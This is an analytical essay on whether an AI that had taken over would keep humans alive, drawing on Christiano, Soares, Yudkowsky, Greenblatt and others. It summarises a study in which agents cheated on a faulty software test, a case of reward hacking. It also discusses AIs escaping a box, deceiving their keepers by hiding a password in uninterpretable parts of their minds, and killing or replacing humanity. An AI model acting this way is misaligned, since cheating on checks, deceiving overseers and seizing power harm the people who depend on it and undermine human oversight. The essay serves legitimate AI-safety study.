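Training can remove a trait only if the trait affects the reward. Suppose kindness lowers a model's average score by a fraction *δ*, and the model's scores vary between attempts by a fraction *σ* for unrelated reasons. Detecting the effect of kindness then takes roughly (*σ*/*δ*)² attempts. If *σ* is 10%, that means about a hundred attempts when kindness lowers the score by 1%, but about 10¹⁶ when it lowers the score by a billionth.

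This is why Christiano can expect a tiny amount of kindness to survive ordinary training but not long training on cases where kindness is a serious liability. An AI that learned by fighting wars or driving hard bargains might meet many such cases, and they could remove its concern for humans before any AI had taken over.

Markets could favor AIs that care about humans or AIs that don't. People don't want an assistant that treats them badly, but the owner of a chemical plant might prefer an AI manager that doesn't object to poisoning a river. Assadi suggests that competition could make digital minds more focused, more committed to their work or more afraid of doing it badly. He thinks they might also lose goals that no longer helped them, as whales lost their feet.

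Any market pressure to be kind to humans would end with the takeover, because humans could no longer pay for AIs or retrain them. Competition might still favour AIs that treated each other well. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that natural selection made humans nice because they had to live together in tribes, so it doesn't always destroy niceness. But members of a tribe could return or withhold favours, which powerless humans couldn't do.

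The behavior of AIs in groups may also change much faster than selection could change it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. Agents could be honest, by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

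In the first round of the team experiment, before agents had any teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with only 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Behavior in groups can evidently change quickly when agents expect cheating to work. But the experiments measured whether agents obeyed a rule about software tests, so they are only slight evidence about whether AIs would stop wanting people to live.

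### What a billionth costs

Suppose that in each generation a caring lineage grows by a fraction *s* less than an uncaring one. After *n* generations, the ratio of its size to its rival's has changed by a factor of

(1 − *s*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*sn*)

This factor reaches one half when *n* is about 0.69/*s*. If care reduces growth by a billionth per generation, the caring lineage's odds halve after about 7 × 10⁸ generations, which is more than 13 million years at one generation a week.

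AIs could copy themselves far more often than once a week, and at one generation a second the same process would take only 22 years. But copying makes a lineage more powerful only if it also gains the hardware and energy to run the copies. On Ord's figures, growing from humanity's present power supply to that of the whole affectable universe takes about 111 doublings. A lineage that lost a billionth at each doubling would end up about one part in ten million smaller than its rivals.

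Space travel might also involve fewer generations than Hanson assumed. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on. Probes that travel directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations. Selection could continue after the AIs had claimed everything, as new systems replaced old ones, but a disadvantage of a billionth would still take a very long time to matter.

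The result is very different if caring for humans requires an AI to pause while it is racing other AIs. Suppose two equally large AIs double their industry every month, and one stops growing for a month to move people into shelters. It ends the month half as large as its rival and stays that way as long as both grow at the same rate. In general, a pause of length *t* multiplies an AI's size relative to its rival by 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time its industry takes to double.

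| Time industry takes to double | Relative size after a month's pause |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 99.6% |
| 1 year | 94% |
| 1 month | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 22% |

Hanson puts the world economy's doubling time since the Industrial Revolution at fifteen years, and guesses it might fall to two weeks after another transition of that kind. An AI without rivals would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month, but one in a close race could lose half its strength.

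An AI that cared only slightly about humans wouldn't accept such a loss. Suppose each AI gets a share of the universe in proportion to its size, and the two would have had equal shares without the pause. The pause cuts the caring AI's share from a half to a third, so it loses a sixth of the universe. That is about 170 million times the most it would give up for humans if it gave them a weight of one part in a billion. If the larger AI could destroy the smaller one, the loss would be greater still. The caring AI would therefore keep growing and let people die, even though it cared about them as much as before.

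In his reply to Tyre, Greenblatt similarly argued that selection would mainly favour AIs that care about long-run power, and that an AI with a small additional concern for humans could still do whatever it needed to keep its power. Another participant objected that long-run power is no use to an AI that doesn't survive the short run. Greenblatt answered that a capable AI would see this and look after its short-term survival too.

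But he accepted that saving people could take vastly more resources in an all-out race. If AIs were about to boil the oceans and couldn't coordinate, an AI that gave humans a millionth or a billionth of its concern might not have enough resources for the shelters. He was optimistic that they would coordinate before it came to that.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how much an AI would have to give up to care for humans while competing with other AIs. Competition would hardly weaken the concern if caring took a billionth of a mature AI's resources, but it could eliminate the concern if caring meant losing a month's growth in a close race.

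### Losing the concern by accident

When concern for humans takes almost no resources, selection barely acts against it, but nothing protects it from being lost by accident. Suppose each new generation has a probability *μ* of losing the concern when its parent redesigns it, and later redesigns never restore it. After *n* generations, a fraction (1 − *μ*)ⁿ of lineages still have it. If *μ* is one in a million, half of the lineages lose it within about 700,000 generations. Selection would take about a thousand times longer to halve the odds of having the concern if its disadvantage, *s*, were one billionth per generation. Accidents remove the concern faster than selection does whenever *μ* is larger than *s*.

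Error correction could make *μ* extremely small for exact copies. But an AI that only copied itself exactly might fall behind rivals that kept improving their designs, so competition would push it to take the risk of redesigning itself.

Luck also matters when the number of competitors is limited. In the standard models of population genetics, selection against a trait has little effect unless the trait's proportional disadvantage, *s*, multiplied by the number of competitors exceeds about one. If *s* is a billionth and there are far fewer than a billion competing AIs, chance largely decides the outcome. A concern that 30% of them had at the start would then have about a 30% chance of eventually spreading to all of them, and would otherwise disappear.

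One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that coordination between AIs might even reduce kindness, because without coordination some AIs would be more likely to keep small leftover values that nobody had selected against or deliberately removed.

### One protector or one destroyer

How much it matters if many AIs lose the concern may depend on whether one caring power can protect humans from the others, or one uncaring power can kill everyone. Suppose ten AIs share control of the world, and each has an independent 50% chance of caring enough to save people. Humans survive in all but about one case in a thousand if one caring AI is enough to protect them, but in only about one case in a thousand if one uncaring AI is enough to kill them. If all ten are copies of the same model, the chance that humans survive could be close to 50% under either assumption.

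The heat from one uncaring AI's industry could be enough to ruin the climate for everyone on Earth. To keep Earth livable, the caring AIs would have to prevent this by force, threats or payment. A sealed shelter needs less cooperation, since one AI could build and guard it. A single caring AI is therefore more likely to save a small population than to keep the whole planet livable.

An AI's ability to guard even a shelter for humans depends on whether defence is easier than attack. In his 2008 account, Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. But he thought attackers might have the resources for long-range weapons that would destroy the settlement and everyone in it. An AI that wanted to capture the site would have no use for those weapons, but one at war with the AI protecting it could use them.

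A reader of Arnold's argument pointed out that if a power could defend some region perfectly, humans there could survive even if they lost the rest of the universe. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith identified "locust-like" values, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, as the hardest for good values to compete with. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that doing nothing about such locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if war in space didn't strongly favour defence. That estimate is about the value of the whole future, so it doesn't measure the chance that people on Earth would survive.

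### Could AIs escape the competition?

Assadi describes three developments that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or defences so strong that each power can ignore its rivals. If nothing else could stop it, competition will decide the future if none of the three appears. For example, if each has a 50% chance of appearing when the others haven't, competition has at least a 12.5% chance of deciding the future. Assadi was writing about whether humanity will choose its own future, but the same reasoning applies to AIs after a takeover.

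A single dominant AI would act as a world government. Fast growth makes dominance easier by turning a short lead in time into a huge lead in size. If industry doubles every month, an AI that is a year ahead of its nearest rival is about 4,000 times as large. It could pause for a month to build shelters and still be about 2,000 times as large. But humanity's survival would then depend on the values of one AI, and that AI would have to stop its own copies from competing with each other.

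Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of Earth's habitable future. That matters less to people alive at the takeover. If the AI kept control for a few centuries, they would be safe from competition for the rest of their lives.

If several AIs remained, they could agree to pause together. If two rivals both stopped for a month, their relative sizes wouldn't change, and each would lose only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies it could have reached. An indifferent AI would want something in return for this loss, but an AI that gave humans a weight of one part in a billion could compensate its rival, accept its own loss, and still consider the deal worthwhile.

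The hard part is enforcing the agreement. Assadi points out that states, unlike companies, have no government above them to enforce their contracts. States also struggle to prove how strong they are without giving away military secrets. AIs might do better because they could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a system with the power to enforce the agreement. Tyre thinks superintelligences may well manage something like this.

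People have sometimes solved such problems without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each licensed fisher moved one place along every day, and they watched each other for cheating. But they had to keep fishing beside the same neighbours. An AI that could gain permanent control by cheating once would have much less reason to worry about how other AIs would respond.

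An agreement would also have to come early. Hanson argues that while growth near Earth is fast, anyone who leaves to compete elsewhere risks being overrun later by a richer and more advanced force. Once growth slows and enough colonists with different values are far enough away, threats from the centre no longer work, and competition can continue without limit. The deadline for people on Earth is probably much earlier, because industry could overheat the planet before any colonists leave.

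AIs might have reason to spare humans even without caring about them. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights so they come to rely on the same system as humans. An AI that helped rob or kill humans would weaken the rules that protected its own property, and it might be the next victim. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks enforcing such contracts would be easier and safer than trying to control later generations' values.

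These proposals work only if AIs can't exclude humans from the rules while still following the rules among themselves. American settlers' legal system protected their own property while they took land from the people already living on it. A property system that restrained AIs would be more likely to prevent a takeover than to protect people after one, because AIs that followed it would never take all power against humans' wishes.

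The AIs could also build a joint successor that gave some weight to each of their goals. This would end the competition between them, but it could dilute their concern for humans. If only one of a hundred equally powerful AIs gave humans a weight of one part in a billion, the successor would give humans a weight of 10⁻¹¹. That is less than the 2 × 10⁻¹¹ it would lose by waiting a month to build shelters, so it would let people die. If half of the AIs had the same concern, the successor would give humans a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would be enough for it to preserve Earth even if that meant a year's delay.

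A patient AI might not need any agreement with its rivals, because it could compete as hard as they do and act on its other values later. Carl Shulman illustrated this in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to create happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they tell their probes to start creating happy lives only once there is little left to claim. Shulman suggested that carrying these instructions might slow the probes by a trillionth, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years.

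Hanson agreed in the comments that this could work for colonists patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

But this strategy protects an AI's values much better than it protects people. An AI can wait ten billion years to create happy lives, but it can't wait that long to rescue humans from a planet that is overheating now. Unless it sheltered people or stored them as uploads during the race, when delays would hurt its competitive position most, nobody would be left to save afterward.

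## Would lasting concern preserve people as they are?

Even if an AI's concern for humans survived the AI's own reflection and its competition with other AIs, the AI would still have to decide what caring for them involved. It might let the people now alive live as they chose. It might also alter them, copy them or replace them with something it liked better, and believe it had cared for them just as well.

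### Kindness and pseudokindness

Soares raised this problem in his exchange with Christiano under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thought Christiano's word "kindness" had too many connotations and replaced it with "pseudokindness", by which he meant satisfying weak agents' preferences in some sense. An AI that spent a trillionth of its resources this way would be "pico-pseudokind". Ordinary kindness suggests treatment the recipient would be glad of, but the recipient might not be glad of pseudokindness.

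He accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences "in precisely the right way". But a person's preferences could mean what they ask for, what their choices suggest they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which researchers call their extrapolated volition. A smoker who says he wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes would get very different help depending on which of these the AI cared about. Babies are a harder case, because an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, and the baby has no opinion about that.

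Soares accepted that a superintelligence could work out which interpretation humans would endorse, but he doubted that it would care about that one, since there are so many others.

Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind, which would undermine Christiano's use of them as an example. He wrote that he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he wouldn't simply satisfy them if the same $5 could do so in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship and not simply grant its wishes. People who help weaker creatures usually want to improve them a little by human standards, and an AI might want to improve humans by its own standards.

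### Wishes, edits and copies

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI has acquired millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and uses a millionth or a billionth of the universe to satisfy that one. They then illustrate how this could still go badly, though they don't expect an AI to care even this much.

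In one case, the AI grants any wish that anyone makes, within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity lasts until somebody wishes for its destruction. That could happen soon, because even if only one person in a billion would make that wish, about eight such people are alive today. But this AI would have to be very strange, since it would satisfy one person's preference by frustrating those of the billions who want to go on living.

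In a variant of this scenario, the AI keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and then grants each of them wishes. All but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives. This variant is harder to dismiss because the AI has given everyone exactly what they asked for, and no one else has grounds to object.

An AI could also govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. People living then might find those values as hard to tolerate as we would find the values of the 1020s.

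*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, presents the case of edited humans. It compares an AI's concern for humans with people's concern for nature. People campaign for pandas, but few noticed when the gastric-brooding frog died out, and many would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Some flies and wasps lay their eggs inside living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. With good enough technology, many people would at least want to equip the larvae with an anaesthetic for their hosts. An AI might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent and create a new breed of humans without music or loneliness.

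The comparison is uncomfortable because most readers would probably approve of changing the flies. People who could never feel lonely might not miss anyone who died, though losing loneliness might sound like a benefit.

In the last case, the AI decides it can't spare much matter for humans. It scans everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulated world and leaves them alone. Whoever first learns to control that world becomes its dictator and rules until the stars die out, since nobody outside will intervene. The AI could prevent this quite easily, perhaps by giving each person a region that no one else could alter. But it would do so only if it cared how people lived, not just that they existed.

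### How stronger aims shape a weak concern

Most of these cases arise because an AI could interpret what people want in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the edited humans differently. They argue that an AI's preferences affect one another, so its other preferences would distort a small preference for preserving humans. A weak concern might ensure that humans exist, while much stronger aims determined what they were like.

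We can extend the earlier model to show this. Let *ε* be the weight that the AI puts on humans. Let *δ* be the fraction of their value that it thinks would be lost if it replaced them with a substitute, and let *g* be what its other aims would gain. The AI makes the replacement when

*g* > *εδ*

Suppose that *ε* is one part in a billion and that the AI considers the substitute 99% as good as the original, so that *δ* is 1%. It then replaces people for any gain above 10⁻¹¹, the value of a fifth of a galaxy. If it values people and the substitute equally, *δ* is zero and any gain, however small, is enough.

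An AI might replace people with a substitute that uses fewer resources. On the earlier estimates, uploads take about 10⁻¹² of an AI's resources and shelters about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An AI with the same *ε* would therefore scan everyone and let their bodies die unless it considered an upload at least 2% worse than a living person.

An AI could also replace humans with a substitute because it likes the substitute better. AI 2027, a fictional scenario, ends with an AI killing almost everyone with biological weapons and storing scans of their brains. It then engineers human-like creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", and they sit in offices excitedly approving of everything it does. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thought that if any goals about humans got into the AI, the usual result would be crude simulated people who praised its work around the clock.

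Soares gives a bleaker version in a parable reprinted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, in which an AI fills the galaxies with puppet shows that no one watches. The roughly human-shaped puppets satisfy drives the AI acquired in training, but they feel nothing.

However, an AI has a reason to redesign people only if its stronger aims concern people or things like them. If it mainly wanted to study physics, editing humans would take some effort and gain it nothing, so *g* would be zero or less. It might still prefer uploads because they use fewer resources, but it would have no reason to remove anyone's love of music. The AI most likely to redesign people is one that training left with strong, slightly wrong desires about them, such as a desire for their approval. But this kind of AI is also the most likely to care about humans at all.

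Greenblatt thinks such strong desires about the state of living people are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected would probably come to endorse something less specific. A less specific desire would make the AI less inclined to rewire anyone, but it would also give the AI less reason to keep these particular people, since something else could satisfy it.

### Consulting people or leaving them alone

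Christiano thought Soares made the target look much narrower than it is. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he wrote that when ordinary people try to help some creatures and find that the creatures really dislike the proposed help, they will try something else. He thought a few utilitarians might press on for the greater good, but most people would ask the creatures, learn that they don't want to die, and not kill them.

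He imagined a weak alien species waiting for humans to arrive. One alien hopes that the humans, who have nothing to gain from murder and seem to care a little about being nice, will let the aliens carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will impose some transformation as bad as murder. Christiano argued that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect their autonomy too, and that a helper can avoid killing everyone without calculating anyone's extrapolated volition.

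Soares answered that human preferences aren't very consistent, so people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This worried him more than help that people would hate. He noted that teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they could. Suppose a woman approves 200 changes in a row, each of which leaves 99% of her current values intact. Only about 13% of her original values would remain. An AI that consulted her before each change would never hear an objection, but she might object if it described the end result to her before the first one.

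Another participant asked whether the worst case was just leaving the aliens alone. If he feared ruining them, he wouldn't give them any power or wisdom. A commenter similarly suggested that the simplest form of pseudokindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI seals off people and their surroundings and lets them carry on. He added that a sealed world can still go wrong by itself, and gave the example of the danger from AI, which arose on Earth. The dictator of the simulated world is another example. Still, people the AI left alone would face only the kinds of danger that humans have always posed to one another.

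To leave people where they are, an AI would have to preserve Earth, which might take ten times as much of its resources as building shelters. If it moved people into shelters instead, it would have to decide for them how much space they had and how many children there was room for.

Christiano's reply is strongest against the idea that an AI would care about people's preferences and kill them anyway. Another commenter wrote that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep preference that almost any measure of what humans want would include it. Soares partly conceded the point, saying that an AI with random drives might keep people and warp them, or might confine them and then give them power before they had the wisdom to use it. At least one other participant already expected a similar outcome. But Soares had earlier guessed that there are so many ways of caring about weak agents that people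 would mostly end up dead.

Soares and Christiano still disagreed about which kind of caring is simple. Soares could believe that many minds might come to want to grant weak agents' wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that they would want to do right by weak agents in a way that humans would find reasonable. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival, because asking people whether they want to die requires very little wisdom. He says less in his reply about what would happen to them over the following thousand years.

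### Concern for minds in general

An AI might also care about all kinds of minds, with no special attachment to humans. This could be worse for humans than a narrower concern.

People often justify giving animals less weight on the grounds that humans are more intelligent or have richer feelings and relationships. An AI that learned this principle could apply it to minds that surpassed humans in these ways, and conclude that humans deserve as little weight against them as squirrels do against people who need a dam built where the squirrels live. The AI could create such minds itself. It might then see even a small sacrifice for humans as immoral, because every month spent protecting them would delay a better world.

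The AI could also replace humans in order to support a larger number of other beings. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If a digital mind as happy as a person ran on one watt, the AI could support a hundred of them with the same power. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that counts all living things almost equally and therefore builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. A rule that all minds above some threshold count the same would not protect humans from an AI that wanted as many such minds as possible, because it would do best by filling the universe with minds just above the threshold.

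The AI might keep caring about humans and still replace them. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Habryka expected an AI that cared about something human-like to take an exaggerated ideal as its model. He speculated that for a language model, this ideal might be a mind far better than any human at producing internet text. Another commenter doubted that this would be so bad, and bet that even extremely optimised humans would still be people in the ways he cared about. He may be right, but if the AI built its ideal humans from scratch, they would not include the people alive today.

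A concern for the particular individuals who already exist would protect people here, because no number of new minds could satisfy it. Christiano's definition of kindness has this feature. But such a concern doesn't guarantee a future for humanity. One participant in the thread loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. An AI with the same attitude might give everyone alive a long and pleasant life and see no reason for them to have children. Soares thought that even a good outcome like this would be "ultimately-childless". If people still died of old age, humanity would be extinct within the 300 years that Greenblatt's definition allows.

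Some people would accept replacement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, given that humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying that it "would be OK" if humans were holding the universe back. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they too care about non-human minds, but don't expect an AI to fill the universe with minds that feel anything. Their reply wouldn't apply to an AI that did care about minds in general. Sutton might well approve if such an AI filled the universe with happiness, but the people it replaced would still be dead.

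### What kind of life, and who would call it survival?

Life in a reserve could be very good. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to humans would set aside about twenty galaxies for them, so any hardship would come from the AI's indifference to how people lived rather than from scarcity. If the AI wanted only a living population of a certain size, it would have no reason to provide more than food, air and medicine, or to let anyone leave. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a happy "terrarium" would be a tragedy, because humans could otherwise have filled the stars with life.

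The outcome could also be much worse. A participant in the thread asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its concern to protecting weak agents couldn't devote another trillionth to other human-like preferences, such as enjoying power over others or watching enemies suffer. He thought he might prefer, for selfish reasons, that the AI kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could well care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted, and Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, allowed for outcomes as bad as death or worse.

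Uploads divide opinion most clearly. Soares wrote that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies while an AI kept a backup. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported a survey, completed by 1,785 philosophers, that included a similar case in which a teletransporter destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. About 35% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and 40% that you would die. An upload seems harder to accept as survival because the copy has no living body.

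People interested in being frozen for later revival may be more open to being uploaded, even if the process destroys their brain. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years after such an upload as about themselves today.

Philosophers were much less divided about the experience machine, which gives its users whatever experiences they like. When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether they would enter it, 77% said no and 13% said yes. This suggests few people would want an AI to keep them blissful in a simulation or rewire them to be content. But the question is about giving up a real life, and some of those who refused might choose the machine if the alternative were death.

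| Outcome | What would continue | What people would lose | Would it count as survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth stays livable | Bodies, families and most of daily life | Power over the wider world | Almost everyone would say yes |
| A sealed reserve | The bodies and memories of those inside | Their homes, and much control over their lives | Yes, for those inside |
| Uploads | Memories and character | Bodies | People disagree; Greenblatt says yes if the person would accept it |
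| An altered population | Bodies, and perhaps memories | Whatever the AI removed | Greenblatt says no if the change is extreme and lacks informed consent |
| Human-like substitutes | A resemblance | Everyone now alive | Soares says no |

Greenblatt's test depends on what each person would accept, so the same scan could count as survival for one person and death for another. He also counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it because she strongly disliked her life afterwards. An AI that consulted people, as Christiano expects ordinary helpers to do, could scan those who were willing and build shelters for the rest. But an AI that gave humans a weight of one part in a billion, and thought uploads as good as bodies, would have no reason of its own to ask people whether they wanted to be uploaded.

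## Could anyone pay an AI to spare humans?

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone paid it to. It would spare them if the payment raised *v*, the value it places on their survival, above *c*, what it loses by sparing them. Humans could try to pay for themselves. If they couldn't, the payment would have to come from aliens or from humans in another branch, one of the alternative histories that exist side by side under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

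### What humans have to sell

Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage, and some people expect superintelligences to trade with humans instead of killing them because of it. Yudkowsky disputes this inference in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

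| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

To reach the last row, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. By trading two buns per hot dog, each country gets what it imports with less work than making it at home.

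These calculations assume that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour out of every 26. If it could save two hours by driving the Sylvanians out and using their land itself, a selfish Freedonia would do that. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily more profitable than their land.

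After a takeover, humans would be in Sylvania's position but far weaker. To pay for Earth's sunlight, they would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Suppose a machine running on one watt could do a person's job. Ignoring the price of the machine, the AI would pay the person no more than the price of one watt for the work, but her body needs 100 watts. Comparative advantage implies that some job is worth giving her, but not that she could live on the wage.

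A seller also has to be the cheapest source. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from an Oreo, but he won't pay you $77 for yours when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Humans have something better to offer before the takeover, when an AI still depends on people to build and run it. They could offer it freedom in return for a share of the universe. But they would have to free the AI first, and afterwards nobody could force it to hand over the share. Some decision theorists have argued that certain agents would do so anyway.

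### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other does. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play once, in separate rooms. Each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $2 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

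You get a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Two agents who reason this way end up with $1 each, although they could have had $2 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that each agent has an accurate model of the other's mind and can predict what the other will decide, including how it will reason about the first agent's decision. An agent can then adopt a policy of cooperating only with agents it predicts will cooperate with it. Two agents with this policy get $2 each, even though neither has sent the other a message or affected the other's room.

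The predictions needn't be perfect. Suppose the other agent predicts your choice correctly with probability *p* and does whatever it predicts you will do. You then earn 2*p* on average by cooperating and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* by defecting, so you should cooperate if *p* is more than three quarters.

In principle, the rooms could be in different galaxies or different branches. An AI might leave an inhabited planet alone because it predicts that a distant civilisation will make some of what the AI wants if and only if the AI spares the planet.

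Such agents cooperate only when their own cooperation is what gets the other side to cooperate. People who learn about them often conclude that they would be friendly to one another, and some have hoped that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for this reason. Soares argued against this hope in 2022. He pointed out that if one of these agents played the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent would defect, because the rock would cooperate regardless and $3 is more than $2. Humans who build an AI without being able to tell how it will treat them are in much the same position as the rock.

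Soares acknowledges that an agent might still spare the rock if most of the agents it expected to deal with later would refuse to cooperate with anyone who exploits rocks. But he doubts that the universe contains many such enforcers, and thinks that together they would probably have less to offer the AI than it could gain by betraying humanity.

### Could humans tell an honest AI from a traitor?

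Soares then considers the most favourable case for human bargaining. Someone has an AI locked in a box, the AI can't hack or manipulate its way out, and they can refuse to release it unless it will hand over half the universe. He thinks all of this is unrealistic, and expects that the AI would easily get past its keepers or that some organisation would release it because a competitor was close behind.

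Even in this case, the keeper's decision has to depend on what the AI will really do. Let *a* be the probability that the keeper releases an AI that would keep the bargain, and *b* the probability that the keeper releases one that would break it. An AI that gives up a share *s* of the universe gets *a*(1 − *s*) on average, while a traitor gets *b*. Keeping the bargain is the better policy only if

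*s* < 1 − *b*/*a*

To get half the universe, the keeper must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a traitor. A keeper who can't tell them apart is equally likely to release either, and should expect nothing. Soares describes someone who looks over an AI's code, guesses there is a 50% chance it will share, and releases it because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than the alternatives. This person would also release any traitor that looked the same.

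The formula seems to make small requests much easier. To get a billionth of the universe, the keeper would only need to be very slightly better than chance at spotting traitors. One critic complained that Soares began with the hope of getting a few stars but spent most of his effort on the much more ambitious hope of getting half the universe.

Soares returns to the smaller request, a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He thinks an AI could be sure enough, even at that scale, that the keeper's decision hadn't depended on how the AI later behaved. That much certainty takes about as much evidence as 75 or 80 coin tosses, and an AI with a star's resources could study records and brain scans to see what the keeper had examined. People are generally somewhat more willing to release good AIs than bad ones, but the AI would consider whether they could have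 detected its own dishonesty in particular. They couldn't have if they had looked in the wrong place.

A dishonest AI would have even more reason to seem easy to read than an honest AI would have to make its mind easy to read. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret, and cooperates only with those perceptive enough to find it. Advanced aliens could find the password and trade with the AI, but humans would see a mind that looked mostly trustworthy and would lose everything.

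A rival AI could also offer a better deal than the humans. One reader imagined an AI that wants paperclips, whose keepers demand half the universe, while another laboratory is about to release an AI that wants staples. The first AI could refuse the humans' terms on the understanding that the second would fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. The first would then get three quarters instead of half, the second a quarter instead of nothing, and humans would get nothing.

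Finally, Soares argues that anyone who could check whether an AI would keep such a bargain wouldn't need to make one. They could keep the AI switched off unless it wrote the code for a different AI, and they could check that the new AI would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans value. In his view, understanding an AI well enough to trade with it is no easier than understanding it well enough to build a good one.

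This is a strong argument against expecting an AI to reward humans for having built it. People currently release models whose inner workings they only partly understand, so their decisions can't depend much on what a model would do once it held all the power. The argument is weaker if the one offering the AI something in exchange for sparing humans is a superintelligence that could predict the AI's conduct much better than humans can.

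### Humans who succeeded elsewhere

The nearest such payers would be humans in branches where alignment succeeded, who would have help from a superintelligence. For them to save anyone, such branches must exist, people there must want to rescue humans in branches where alignment failed, and the AI must believe that they would pay if it spared humans and not otherwise.

Both sides could gain from a trade if they valued resources differently. An AI might want as many paperclips as possible, counted across all branches, while most humans would give up a few extra planets in a branch they control to keep their families alive in one they lost. The humans could make paperclips out of several of their own planets in return for the AI sparing one Earth. The trade is bad for anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, because it uses up more planets than it saves. David Matolcsi accepts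 this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a reply to Soares and Yudkowsky, but he wants to make the trade anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

Soares doubted that the survivors would pay an AI to spare humans. He guessed that one big universe could hold more than twice as much fun as two small ones, since people enjoy themselves more together. A commenter thought this was badly wrong and estimated that a tiny fraction of the universe would satisfy their own preferences almost entirely. Matolcsi answered that the survivors needn't all agree, because those who cared could pay out of their own resources, as he intends to do. He added that if Soares and Yudkowsky really expected survivors to refuse, then whenever they warn parents that AI will kill their children, they should also mention that promising about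 a billionth of humanity's future resources could make this much less likely.

### How much weight do the surviving branches have?

How much survivors can offer in paperclips depends on the weight of their branches. On the many-worlds reading, a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes produces two sets of branches, each with half the original weight. An AI that cares about the total across all branches would count a paperclip in a branch with a quarter of the original weight as a quarter of a paperclip.

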